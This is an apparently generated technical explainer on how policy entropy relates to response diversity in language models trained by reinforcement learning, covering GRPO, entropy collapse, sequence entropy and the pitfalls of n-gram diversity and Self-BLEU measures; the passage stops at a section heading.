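# Policy entropy and response diversity in RL-trained language models: how they relate and how to measure diversity

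## What policy entropy and response diversity are

Policy entropy measures how widely a language model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens, averaged over the responses it writes. Researchers track it while training the model by reinforcement learning. Response diversity is how much a model's responses differ from one another, usually when it answers the same prompt many times. Policy entropy tends to fall during training, often steeply, and many researchers read the fall as a sign that the responses are growing more alike. For instance, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey of reward design, treats falling policy entropy as a way to diagnose "diversity collapse". Whether that inference is sound depends a good deal on what "diversity" means.

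### How a model writes, and how training changes it

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the text so far. A program draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it, and repeats the process until it draws an end marker. A setting called temperature controls how the probabilities are spread: a low temperature concentrates them on the most likely tokens, and a high temperature makes them more even. Because the draws are random, the same prompt can produce different responses. In reinforcement learning, the model is called a *policy*, meaning a probability distribution over responses to a prompt.

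Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains the policy on tasks whose final answers a program can check, mainly mathematics and coding. One widely used RLVR algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced for a mathematics model and later used for its reasoning model R1. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025) describes the procedure in its supplement. For each prompt, the current policy samples a group of responses, often eight or sixteen. A checker gives each response a reward, typically 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. The algorithm turns each reward into an *advantage* by subtracting the group's mean reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation.

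Suppose two of eight responses are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct response gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Every token in a response gets that response's advantage. The update makes tokens with positive advantages more probable and tokens with negative advantages less probable, and a clipping rule limits how much a single batch can change any probability.

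The reward does not depend on variety. Two correct responses each get an advantage of 1.73 whether they are near-copies or use unrelated methods. Yet the algorithm needs some variety to work, because when all eight responses are right, or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to the update.

### Entropy

Shannon entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is. For options with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, it is H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, measured in nats because the logarithm is natural. A fair coin has an entropy of 0.69 nats, a choice between two options at 95% and 5% has 0.20, and a certain outcome has 0.

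Most papers on RLVR use "policy entropy" to mean token entropy, which is the entropy of the full next-token distribution at each position in a sampled response, averaged over positions and responses. This average is usually well below the entropy of a fair coin flip, because most tokens in a piece of mathematics are nearly determined by the preceding text. For example, if one token in ten were a fair coin flip and the other nine were certain, the average would be 0.07 nats. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) reports that tokens that guide or connect steps of reasoning, such as "first", "because" and "however", consistently have higher entropy.

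### Entropy collapse and why trainers watch it

Entropy collapse occurs when token entropy falls to a very low level during training. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization*, used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open mathematics model with seven billion parameters. The model's token entropy started at about 0.25 nats, dropped sharply within 50 steps and soon came close to zero. Entropy fell more slowly in a search agent described in the practitioners' guide *What Broke & Why* (2026), from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps. The guide recommends logging entropy from the first step.

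Trainers worry about low entropy because reinforcement learning depends on trying different responses. If the policy puts nearly all its probability on one continuation, it rarely samples the alternatives, so a better method among them may never earn a reward.

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, gave this concern a quantitative form. They trained 11 base models from four families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics and code. Without measures to hold entropy up, it fell steeply at the start and went on falling towards zero, while accuracy on validation problems rose fast and then levelled off. On average, 73% of the entropy loss and 76% of the accuracy gain came in the first 200 of 2,400 gradient steps. By step 800 the figures were 94% and 93%. Across these runs a single curve related the two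 quantities:

R = −a exp(H) + b

Here R is validation accuracy, H is token entropy, and a and b are constants fitted for a given model and training set. Accuracy rises as entropy falls, with diminishing returns. A drop from 0.5 to 0.1 nats adds about 0.54a to accuracy, and the remaining drop to zero can add only about 0.11a more. At zero entropy the formula gives R = −a + b, which Cui and colleagues interpret as the highest accuracy the run can reach.

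Two smooth curves that each move in one direction are easy to fit to one another, so the good fit alone is modest evidence. The forecasts are better evidence. With a and b fitted on only the first 36 training steps of the Qwen2.5 models, the fitted curve predicted accuracy over the next 200 steps with an average error of 0.9 percentage points in mathematics and 1.2 in code.

Cui and colleagues explain the fall in entropy by the covariance between how probable a token already is and how much the update favours it. In the 95/5 example above, if the common token appears in responses that earn positive advantages, the update might move the split to 98/2, which lowers entropy from 0.20 to 0.10 nats. If the rare token has the positive advantage instead, the split might move to 90/10, which raises entropy to 0.33 nats. The researchers derived this relationship for an idealised policy in which every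 token in every context has its own adjustable score (real networks share parameters across contexts), then measured the covariance in a GRPO run. It stayed positive throughout, so training on the whole favoured tokens that were already probable.

### Does accuracy have to cost entropy?

The fitted relation describes runs with no intervention to control entropy. It is much weaker evidence that a model must lose entropy to gain accuracy, and Cui and colleagues warn that it may not be universal, since other groups saw different entropy patterns with other models or with training data from outside the current policy. When they restrained updates on the small share of tokens with the highest covariance, entropy stayed up and the 32-billion-parameter model's average benchmark score rose from 45.8 to 52.2. But a plain entropy bonus tuned to hold entropy steady brought no such gain, and they found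 no relationship between the entropy level they maintained and the model's performance.

Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, tested whether models trade entropy for accuracy. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with an adaptive bonus that switches on whenever entropy drops below its starting level of 0.37 nats. The run ended at 0.31 nats with a mean accuracy of 45.4% on five mathematics benchmarks, while a plain GRPO run ended at 0.018 nats with 45.0%. Token entropy differed seventeenfold between the runs but average accuracy barely differed, which is hard to reconcile with such a trade-off.

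Average accuracy may not reveal the harm, though. Someone who can check answers easily may draw many responses and keep one that works. Pass@k measures performance for that use as the probability that at least one of k sampled responses is correct. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) gave the standard way to estimate it. If c of n sampled responses are correct, and n is at least k, the estimate is 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With two correct responses out of eight, pass@4 is 0.79. The simpler formula 1 − (1 − c/n)ᵏ is biased, and gives 0.68 in this example.

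Pass@k is related to diversity, but only loosely. Chen and colleagues found that higher temperatures work best when k is large, which they attributed to more diverse samples. For one of their models, the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. But if samples are drawn independently, pass@k on a single problem depends only on the chance that one sample is correct. If one model always solves half the problems and never solves the rest, and another solves every problem half the time, both have a pass@1 of 50%, but their pass@10 scores are 50% and 99.9% respectively. Neither score depends on how many different methods the correct responses used.

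Jin and colleagues used Spearman correlation to relate entropy to scores like these across training. It replaces each value in two lists with its rank in that list, then correlates the ranks. The result is 1 if both lists put the items in the same order, −1 if the orders are opposite, and near 0 if the ranks have no consistent tendency to rise or fall together. It doesn't measure the size of the changes, and any two quantities that steadily rise or fall during training will have a correlation close to 1 or −1 whether or not one affects the other.

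The results depend heavily on the task and the score. Entropy's correlation with average accuracy was −0.89 on LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, and 0.42 on AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems. On the instruction-following benchmark IF-Eval, the correlation was 0.63 for average accuracy and −0.32 for pass@64. For pass@64, it was positive on all five mathematics benchmarks, ranging from 0.13 to 0.59. These results mildly support the view that higher entropy helps repeated sampling in the training domain, but they don't support using entropy as a general gauge of performance.

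### Four things "diversity" can mean

Diversity is different from accuracy, and the word "diversity" covers at least four properties that can vary separately. An example problem is "How many diagonals does a convex ten-sided polygon have?" The answer is 35.

Responses can differ in *wording*. One might begin "Each vertex connects to seven others by a diagonal" and another "From any corner we can draw seven diagonals", and both go on to compute 10 × 7 / 2. Measures that compare phrases, such as n-gram diversity and Self-BLEU, detect this difference even though the mathematical solution is the same.

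Responses can differ in *final answer*. A response that omits the halving step gives 70, and one that counts every pair of vertices without subtracting the sides gives 45. When a problem has one correct answer, most of this variety comes from errors, so a model should lose some of it as it improves.

They can differ in *strategy*, the core method regardless of wording or notation. Besides the halving argument, a solver can count all 45 pairs of vertices and subtract the ten sides, or start from a triangle, which has no diagonals, and add vertices one at a time, gaining 2 + 3 + … + 8 = 35 diagonals. All three methods are correct, so the checker gives them the same reward.

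Three imaginary sets of eight responses to the polygon problem show how these properties come apart:

| Eight responses | Wording | Final answers | Strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| The halving argument in eight paraphrases | Varied | One | One |
| One fixed template, but half the responses forget to halve | Nearly uniform | Two | One |
| Terse solutions, some halving and some subtracting the sides | Somewhat varied | One | Two |

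The last property is whether responses *differ from prompt to prompt*. Suppose the model opens its solution to the polygon problem with "Let's break this down step by step", counts each object twice and halves the total. It then does the same when asked for the number of edges of a dodecahedron or the number of handshakes at a party. Its responses to any one prompt might still vary a fair amount, but a reader who goes through a hundred of its solutions to different problems would find them monotonous. Comparing only responses to the same prompt would miss this.

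### The question

Token entropy is an average over individual generation steps, whereas all four kinds of diversity are properties of whole responses or sets of responses. *PrAg-PO* (2026), a paper on training with varied prompt templates, also distinguishes local uncertainty from sequence-level diversity. If fifty tokens in a 500-token response are even choices between two options and the rest are certain, the average entropy is only 0.07 nats per token, but there are 2⁵⁰ (about a quadrillion) possible texts, all of which might reach 35 by halving. Conversely, a single uncertain token near the start, such as "count" or "subtract", can determine which strategy the response follows while barely changing the average.

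Published results differ on whether entropy tracks response diversity. Jin and colleagues report a strong positive correlation between the two, measuring diversity by overlap in wording. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) warns that a model can stay uncertain token by token while its final solutions collapse to a narrow set. In one experiment in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026), token entropy did not distinguish plain GRPO from a version modified to promote diversity, even though the modified version's responses were clearly more varied in meaning. These findings are compatible if token entropy tracks some of the four kinds of diversity and not others, which raises the question of which ones it tracks and under what conditions.

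## How policy entropy is computed and what it leaves out

Token entropy starts from a single position in a response. Write pₜ(v) for the probability that the policy gives to token v at position t, given the prompt and all the text before that position. The entropy there is

Hₜ = −Σᵥ pₜ(v) ln pₜ(v)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The entropy is largest when all tokens are equally likely, which for a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens would give 11.9 nats.

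The formula requires the model's full distribution, including the tokens not drawn. Many sampling programs discard unlikely tokens before each draw, so Papamichalis and Ruane (2026), in *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?*, computed entropy from the raw scores. A logged value also applies only to the temperature used to compute it.

### From one position to a logged average

Training software computes Hₜ at every position of every sampled response and reports one average per training step. Two common ways of taking that average can give quite different numbers. *SCOPE-RL* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a paper on holding entropy near a chosen target, averages token entropy within each response, then averages the results over responses and prompts. *PrAg-PO* instead averages over all tokens in the batch at once, which gives long responses more weight.

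Suppose half of a policy's responses to a prompt are 100 tokens long, with token entropies that add up to 10 nats each, and the other half are 900 tokens long and add up to 18 nats each. The within-response averages are 0.10 and 0.02 nats per token, and the mean of those two averages is 0.06. Pooling all the tokens instead gives 28/1,000, or 0.028 nats per token. Both figures describe the same policy, so anyone comparing entropy values from two papers should first check which average was used in each.

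The average also depends on which texts it covers. Papamichalis and Ruane measured Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small general-purpose model, on GSM8K's grade-school math word problems. Its mean entropy was 0.49 nats when it read reference solutions and 0.09 nats when it wrote its own. An entropy curve logged during training uses the model's own responses, which change from step to step. Part of a fall in entropy may therefore come from the policy writing more predictable text rather than making sharper predictions in the same contexts. Papamichalis and Ruane recommend separating the two effects by running the earlier and later checkpoints over the same fixed set of texts.

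### The chain rule

Token entropy has an exact relation to sequence entropy, the entropy of the distribution over complete responses. The probability of a response o with L tokens is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

P(o) = p₁(o₁) × p₂(o₂) × … × p_L(o_L)

Taking the negative logarithm turns the product into a sum:

−ln P(o) = −ln p₁(o₁) − ln p₂(o₂) − … − ln p_L(o_L)

Now take the expected value of both sides over responses drawn from the policy. The left side becomes the sequence entropy, by definition. On the right, fix the text before position t and average −ln pₜ(oₜ) over the possible next tokens. The result is Hₜ. Averaging over the possible preceding texts as well gives the chain rule:

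Sequence entropy = E[H₁ + H₂ + … + H_L]

A small example shows why the expectation matters. Suppose a response begins with "count" or "subtract", each with probability 0.5. After "count" the rest is fixed, and after "subtract" two endings are equally likely. The three possible responses have probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, so the entropy is 1.04 nats. The chain rule gives the same figure by adding 0.69 nats for the first choice to half of 0.69 for the second, because only half of responses reach it.

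*PrAg-PO* calls sequence entropy a more faithful measure of diversity but intractable to compute. The exact value is intractable because it requires a sum over every response the model could write, but it is much easier to estimate the value by sampling a number of responses to the prompt, adding up the token entropies along each one, and averaging the totals. This estimate is unbiased by the chain rule, and it uses only numbers the software already has.

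### What dividing by length discards

The logged statistic is an average per token, while the chain rule uses a sum over tokens. The two would differ only by a constant factor if every response had the same length, but response lengths vary, and reinforcement learning often changes the typical length.

Wang and colleagues prove that cumulative token entropy equals the entropy of whole responses, assuming a fixed response length. To meet this assumption, they extend shorter responses to the maximum length with padding tokens. Padding is certain once a response has ended, so it adds no entropy, and the equality also holds for responses of varying length. During training, however, they track the sum divided by each response's actual length, to make the statistic less sensitive to length. They note after the proof that this length-normalised average is a practical control signal and does not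 in general equal the entropy of whole responses. The proof is therefore not evidence that average token entropy measures response diversity.

In the earlier example, with its 100-token and 900-token responses, sequence entropy is the average of the two totals, 14 nats. Multiplying the pooled average by the mean length of 500 tokens gives the same figure (0.028 × 500 = 14). Multiplying the within-response average by the mean length gives 30, more than twice the correct value. If training shifts the policy so that 90% of its responses are short, the pooled average roughly doubles, to about 0.06 nats, and the within-response average also rises, but sequence entropy falls to under 11 nats. Someone tracking either average would conclude that the policy had become more varied, although its distribution over whole responses had narrowed.

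Response length does change this much in practice. In *DLER*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025) trained reasoning models to be brief by giving zero reward to any response over a length limit, and their full recipe cut average output length by more than 70%. The recipe included a looser clipping rule, and in a run that used this rule, average entropy rose after an initial drop. But if length falls by 70%, average token entropy has to more than triple to keep sequence entropy the same. The rise is good evidence that the policy stayed uncertain at individual positions, but not that it could produce a wider range of responses.

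Sequence entropy can rise even as token entropy falls if responses get longer. For example, if responses grow from 500 to 2,000 tokens while average entropy falls from 0.20 to 0.07 nats per token, sequence entropy rises from 100 to 140 nats.

### More entropy, fewer strategies

Logging the sum of token entropies or holding length fixed is not enough to measure response diversity, because even a perfect measurement of sequence entropy counts all differences between texts, regardless of kind.

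Two hypothetical policies always write 100-token responses to the same problem. Policy A chooses among four strategies at its first token, each with probability one quarter, and every later token is deterministic. Policy B always uses the same strategy, but at ten places it picks between two synonyms, such as "compute" and "calculate", with equal probability.

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
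| Uncertain positions | 1 | 10 |
| Sequence entropy | ln 4 = 1.39 nats | 10 × ln 2 = 6.93 nats |
| Token entropy | 0.014 nats | 0.069 nats |
| Equally likely texts | 4 | 1,024 |
| Strategies | 4 | 1 |

Policy B has five times the entropy of policy A but only a quarter as many strategies. Length doesn't explain the difference, because it is the same for both. The entropies are correct, since B can write 1,024 different texts and A only four, but they measure variety in texts rather than in strategies. Sequence entropy splits exactly into the entropy of the strategy and the remaining entropy within each strategy, but computing the split requires someone to label the strategies.

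The same arithmetic applies to changes during training. A third policy that picks one of four strategies and then makes ten synonym choices has a token entropy of 0.083 nats. If training removes all the synonym choices but keeps the four strategies, token entropy falls by 83%, to 0.014. If training instead removes three of the four strategies but keeps the synonym choices, token entropy falls by only 17%, to 0.069. Someone tracking only token entropy could therefore mistake the harmless loss of synonyms for a severe entropy collapse and dismiss the serious loss of strategies as noise.

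These policies are artificial. In a real model, the variety of wording and the variety of strategy may well shrink together, in which case entropy could still be a useful indicator of how varied the strategies are. But that would be an empirical fact about particular models and training runs, not a consequence of how entropy is defined.

### A few positions determine the average

In the example, all the entropy came from between one and eleven tokens out of a hundred. Entropy in real reasoning text is less concentrated but still very uneven. A study by Shenzhi Wang and colleagues (not the group behind *SCOPE-RL*), cited by Papamichalis and Ruane, found that roughly 20% of the tokens in written reasoning have high entropy. If those tokens averaged 0.5 nats and the other 80% averaged 0.01, the overall mean would be 0.108 nats, and the high-entropy tokens would account for 93% of it.

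According to the same study, most of the high-entropy tokens are connectives such as "wait" and "thus". Liu and colleagues looked at the tokens whose updates the clipping rule most often cut off, about 1% of all tokens, and found many similar transitional words, such as "Wait", "Hmm" and "Alternatively". These tokens had low probability and high entropy.

### Splitting entropy into connectives and content

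Papamichalis and Ruane turned this observation into an exact decomposition. They divide the vocabulary into two groups. The first, which they call scaffold, holds 71 connectives together with formatting strings, punctuation and white space. The second, called content, holds everything else, including mathematical operators. Choosing a token then amounts to choosing a group and choosing a token within it, so the reasoning behind the chain rule applies to a single position:

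H = H_b(s) + s·H_S + (1 − s)·H_C

Here s is the total probability of all scaffold tokens (roughly, connectives), and H_b(s) = −s ln s − (1 − s) ln(1 − s) is the uncertainty about whether the next token will be a scaffold token. H_S is the entropy of the choice among scaffold tokens, given that one comes next, and H_C is the corresponding entropy for content tokens. The identity is exact at every position, so it also holds for averages over positions.

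Papamichalis and Ruane illustrate the split with two invented positions, one at the boundary between two steps of reasoning and one in the middle of a calculation. All values are in nats:

| Position | Whether to write a connective | Which connective | Which content | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between steps | 0.693 | 0.805 | 0.042 | 1.540 |
| Mid-calculation | 0.098 | 0.033 | 1.316 | 1.447 |

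The boundary has higher total entropy than the calculation, so a method that selects high-entropy positions would pick it first. But the content the model will eventually write there is almost settled. H_C is 0.083 nats at the boundary and 1.343 nats in the calculation, about sixteen times as high.

To see how often this occurs in real models, they took the 20% of positions with the highest entropy and counted those where the two connective terms together exceeded the content term. On GPT-2 and Pythia, two older families of general models, the share was 0 to 3%. It was 26 to 41% on models pretrained on mathematics and on a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, meaning that its developers trained it to imitate R1's written reasoning. The table gives some of the results for models reading GSM8K reference solutions:

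| Model | Mean entropy (nats) | Whether to write a connective | Which connective | Which content | Top-20% positions driven by connectives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2.89 | 7.8% | 6.3% | 86.0% | 0.0% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 1.86 | 10.9% | 9.7% | 79.4% | 3.0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.49 | 18.8% | 7.7% | 73.5% | 20.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.71 | 18.1% | 14.7% | 67.2% | 27.6% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0.79 | 19.4% | 20.9% | 59.7% | 41.4% |

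The last two rows are the most informative, because the distilled model was derived from the mathematics model and both were run on the same text with the same tokenizer. Mean entropy is higher in the distilled model, at 0.79 nats against 0.71. Multiplying each mean by the model's content share gives about 0.47 and 0.48 nats of content entropy, so the whole increase came from connective entropy.

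The percentages need some caution because they depend on the word list and on whose text the model is processing. When Papamichalis and Ruane added articles, prepositions, pronouns and similar words to the scaffold group, the share of top positions driven by that group rose from 0.4% to 28.9% for Pythia-410M. The share for Qwen2.5-1.5B, a general model, rose from 20.7% on reference solutions to 35.3% on its own solutions, which is within the range for mathematical and distilled models. The largest model in the study had three billion parameters.

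Entropy collapse in training can occur mostly in content rather than in connectives. In two reinforcement learning runs on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, entropy fell by a modest 0.13 nats on average, and about 90% of each decline was in content. Simulations by Papamichalis and Ruane show that total entropy and content entropy can change independently. In some, the decline was in connectives, and total entropy fell 46% while content entropy did not change. In others, content entropy fell 79% while total entropy rose 9%.

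The "content" category includes every word not on the word list, whether or not it affects the substance of the response. Policy B's choices between "compute" and "calculate" would all count as content, so the decomposition would not show that B has only one strategy.

### Can a connective choose the strategy?

One objection to setting connectives aside is that the choice of connective may decide the model's strategy. After writing "Wait", a model may check its work and change course, whereas after "So" it may carry on to the answer. If so, the entropy of that choice is the part to keep.

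Papamichalis and Ruane accept that this can happen, and their bound on answer diversity allows for it. Imagine replacing every connective in a response with the same blank. The entropy of the final answer can be no larger than the sum of four amounts:

- the uncertainty about whether each token will be a connective, added up along the response
- the uncertainty about content, weighted by the chance that content comes next and added up in the same way
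- the "leakage", which is the information that the identities of earlier connectives carry into the rest of the blanked text
- any uncertainty about the answer that remains after reading the blanked text.

The last amount is zero if the content tokens determine the answer. Leakage is at least zero and at most the total entropy of the choices among connectives. When leakage is zero, those choices add nothing to the variety of answers, however much entropy they have.

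In their smallest example, all the variety comes from leakage. A model writes "Wait" or "So" with equal probability, then always answers "a" after "Wait" and "b" after "So". The first token is certain to be a connective, and the second is certain given the first, so the first two amounts are both zero. The two answers are still equally likely, which gives 0.69 nats of entropy, all from the choice of connective. In a second example, later tokens do not depend on which connective came before, so the 0.57 nats of connective entropy contribute nothing to the entropy of the answer.

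Nobody has a way to estimate leakage in full and determine which case is closer to real models, but part of it is measurable. At positions where R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B might write a connective, Papamichalis and Ruane substituted different ones and compared the first content token that followed. The connective carried 0.81 nats of information about that token (interval 0.76 to 0.85), more than the 0.69 nats in a fair coin flip, so connectives are not interchangeable.

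This is weaker evidence that words like "Wait" and "So" select strategies. Grammar and habit alone would make some words more common after "Wait" than after "So", and an effect on the next content word may fade before it reaches the method or the answer. The bound is similarly limited because it only sets a maximum. Policy B's 6.93 nats of content entropy allow a wide variety of answers, but the policy could still give the same answer every time.

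## How n-gram diversity and Self-BLEU are computed

N-gram diversity and Self-BLEU measure how much wording a set of responses shares. Both require only the text of the responses, not the model's probabilities. The formulas are simple, but the results depend on the number and length of the responses and on several choices that papers often don't report.

An *n-gram* is a run of n consecutive words or tokens. The response "factor the quadratic then solve" contains five 1-grams (unigrams), four 2-grams (bigrams) such as "factor the", and three 3-grams (trigrams).

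### N-gram diversity

For each n-gram length i from 1 to N, count all the i-grams in the set of responses (Cᵢ) and the number of different ones (Uᵢ). Divide the second count by the first, then multiply the ratios:

N-gram diversity = (U₁/C₁) × (U₂/C₂) × … × (U_N/C_N)

The score is 1 if no n-gram occurs twice and approaches 0 as repetition increases. Jin and colleagues applied both n-gram diversity and Self-BLEU during RLVR training, using this formula with N = 5.

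They credit it to Li, Galley and colleagues (2015), in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, but the original measure was simpler. Li and colleagues were working on chatbots that replied "I don't know" to almost anything. They reported two ratios, distinct-1 and distinct-2, without multiplying them together. These are the numbers of different unigrams and bigrams, each divided by the total number of generated words. On about 2,000 Twitter messages, their best method raised distinct-2 from 0.107 to 0.270.

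Other papers use similar names for different formulas. *A Contrastive Framework for Neural Text Generation* (2022) multiplies the ratios for lengths 2 to 4 within a single text to show whether a model repeats itself. GPT-2 scored 0.04 when it always chose the most likely next token, and human text scored 0.95. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (Shaib et al., 2024) adds the ratios for lengths 1 to 4, so the maximum score is 4.

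### Two sets of three responses

Here are two small sets of responses to a request to solve a quadratic equation:

| | Set one | Set two |
|---|---|---|
| Response 1 | factor the quadratic then solve | factor the quadratic then solve |
| Response 2 | factor the quadratic and solve | write it as two brackets |
| Response 3 | complete the square then solve | split into linear factors first |

Set one contains two strategies, factoring and completing the square. Set two contains only factoring, described in three ways.

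Set one has 15 words, of which 8 are different: "factor", "the", "quadratic", "then", "solve", "and", "complete" and "square". Each response has four bigrams, making 12 in total. Nine are different, because "factor the", "the quadratic" and "then solve" each occur twice. For N = 2, n-gram diversity is therefore 8/15 × 9/12 = 0.40.

In set two, all 15 words and all 12 bigrams are different ("factor" and "factors" count as two words), so the score is 1.0, the highest possible, even though the set contains only one strategy. The set with two strategies scores less than half of that.

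### Self-BLEU

BLEU, a measure from machine translation, scores a candidate translation by its overlap with one or more human reference translations. *Texygen* (Zhu, Lu and colleagues, 2018) proposed Self-BLEU, which scores each generated text against the other generated texts instead. Its purpose was to detect mode collapse, in which a text generator produces only one output or a small family of similar ones. A lower Self-BLEU means less overlap between the texts, which indicates more varied wording.

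Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002), in *Corpus-based Comprehensive and Diagnostic MT Evaluation*, explain how BLEU works. Applied to a set of responses, the calculation has five steps:

1. Take one response as the candidate and all the others as references.
2. For each n-gram length, find the share of the candidate's n-grams that also occur in the references. This share is the *precision*, pₙ.
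3. Clip the counts. An n-gram earns credit at most as many times as it occurs in any single reference. In set one, for example, "solve" occurs once in each response, so a response that read "solve solve solve solve solve" would have a unigram precision of 1/5 instead of 5/5.
4. Take the geometric mean of the precisions and multiply it by a *brevity penalty*. The penalty is 1 if the candidate is at least as long as the reference closest to it in length. Otherwise it is exp(1 − r/c), where c is the candidate's length and r is that reference's length.
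5. Repeat for every response and average the results.

All the responses in set one have five words, so the brevity penalty is always 1. With N = 2, BLEU is the square root of p₁ × p₂:

| Candidate | Matching unigrams | Matching bigrams | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| factor the quadratic then solve | 5/5 | 3/4 | 0.87 |
| factor the quadratic and solve | 4/5 | 2/4 | 0.63 |
| complete the square then solve | 3/5 | 1/4 | 0.39 |

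The average is 0.63. In set two, no two responses share a word, so every precision is zero and Self-BLEU is 0, which is again the most diverse score possible.

The brevity penalty, which stops translation systems from earning a high score with a few safe words, makes short responses look original in Self-BLEU. If the response "factor the quadratic" joined set one, every word and bigram in it would match, but the penalty would cut its BLEU to exp(1 − 5/3) = 0.51. It would then count as more original than the second response in the table, even though that response has some new wording.

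### Why published Self-BLEU values are hard to compare

*Understanding the Quality-Diversity Trade-off in Diffusion Language Models* (2025) found no standard implementation of Self-BLEU and very large differences between the versions in use. At least four choices can change the result.

Self-BLEU depends heavily on the longest n-gram counted. With lengths 1 to 4, which Papineni and colleagues use, set one's score drops to zero, the same as set two's. None of set one's 4-grams occurs in two responses, so one of the four precisions is always zero, which makes their geometric mean zero. Many programs avoid this by *smoothing*, which replaces zero counts with small positive numbers, but their methods differ. *Code to Comment "Translation"* (2020), a comparison of systems that write comments for computer code, found that differences in smoothing and averaging made published BLEU scores difficult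 to compare.

The choice of n-gram length can also change which model looks more diverse. Zhu and colleagues tested six text generators trained on image captions. With n-grams up to length 2, Self-BLEU ranged from 0.916 to 0.966, and TextGAN had the fourth-highest score. With n-grams up to length 5, the range was 0.408 to 0.780, and TextGAN had the second-highest score.

Shaib and colleagues describe Self-BLEU as the similarity between all pairs of texts, whereas the original version by Zhu and colleagues uses all the other texts as references at once. The pairwise version compares a response with only one other at a time, so matches from several responses can't be combined in one score. For set one, the average over pairs is 0.34, compared with 0.63 for the original version.

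A programming error can matter even more. According to *Understanding the Quality-Diversity Trade-off in Diffusion Language Models*, the code that Zhu and colleagues released includes each text among its own references, possibly by mistake. A text always matches itself perfectly, so a program that did this throughout would return 1 for almost any set. The values in the *Texygen* paper go as low as 0.408, so the error probably did not affect those results. A quick way to check a new implementation for this error is to run it on a few completely different texts, which should give a result close to 0.

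### Length

Longer responses usually have lower n-gram diversity because they repeat common words and add few new ones. Suppose a policy uses a vocabulary of 1,000 words, and one checkpoint writes 20 responses of 500 words each. The unigram ratio can't exceed 1,000/10,000, or 0.1. The other ratios are at most 1, so n-gram diversity can't exceed 0.1 either. If a later checkpoint writes 20 responses of 100 words each with the same vocabulary, the limit rises to 1,000/2,000, or 0.5.

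Li and colleagues divided the number of distinct n-grams by the total number of words so that their measure would not favour long sentences, but this overcorrects and penalises them. *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric* (Liu, Sabour and colleagues, 2022) showed this by drawing words from a fixed artificial distribution to make sets of 2,000 "sentences" of equal length. The distinct score fell sharply as the sentences got longer, even though the distribution stayed the same. Real film subtitles showed the same pattern.

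As a result, a checkpoint that learned to write longer responses during reinforcement learning may score lower even if its solutions are just as varied, and one trained to be brief may score higher.

Length can affect Self-BLEU too, since longer references contain more n-grams to match. Shaib and colleagues found only a low correlation between Self-BLEU and length, but they measured it on summaries of different news articles, where almost all the Self-BLEU values were between 0 and 0.05. There was therefore little variation for length to explain. Solutions to a single mathematics problem share far more wording, so the finding may not apply to them.

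### Number of responses

Sampling more responses from the same policy raises Self-BLEU. Every extra response is another reference in which a candidate's n-grams might occur, so the precisions can only rise or stay the same. N-gram diversity falls as responses are added because a larger share of the n-grams repeat earlier ones.

The size of the effect is easy to calculate for an artificial policy. Suppose it chooses at random among 100 equally likely responses of the same length, with no word occurring twice anywhere in the 100. The expected scores are:

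| Responses sampled | N-gram diversity (N = 5) | Self-BLEU | Pairwise Self-BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.87 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| 64 | 0.23 | 0.47 | 0.01 |

Comparing eight responses from one checkpoint with 64 from another would make diversity appear to drop sharply even if it had not changed. The pairwise version avoids this because its expected value depends only on how similar two random responses are.

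Unequal response counts can arise by accident. For instance, if a researcher keeps only correct responses, a more accurate checkpoint will have more of them, and that alone will make its responses look less diverse.

### The product

Multiplying five ratios magnifies small differences between them. If each ratio rises by a fifth, from 0.5 to 0.6, the score rises from 0.031 to 0.078, about two and a half times as high. A reported 60% fall in n-gram diversity may therefore reflect a modest change in repetition at each length. Taking the Nth root of the score turns it back into a typical ratio, 0.5 or 0.6 here. Reporting the ratios separately, as Li and colleagues did, is better still because it shows whether the change is in single words or in longer phrases.

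### Tokenization

Both measures depend on how the text is split into tokens. If a program splits text at spaces, "10 × 7 / 2 = 35" contains seven tokens and "10×7/2 = 35" contains three, and the two share only "=" and "35", so a difference in spacing is treated as a difference in wording. This problem is especially common in mathematical writing, because the same formula can appear in plain text or in typesetting code, and the way a model writes formulas may change during training.

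*A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores* (2018) warns that BLEU scores are comparable only when the reference texts have been processed in the same way. Self-BLEU uses model outputs as references, so every response needs the same processing. *CoTK* (2020), a toolkit for evaluating generated text, does this by joining each model's tokens back into plain text and splitting all the texts again with one tokenizer. This makes the counts consistent, but the tokenizer can still produce different tokens for the same formula written in two ways. Converting formulas to a standard notation first would help.

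### Pooling within or across prompts

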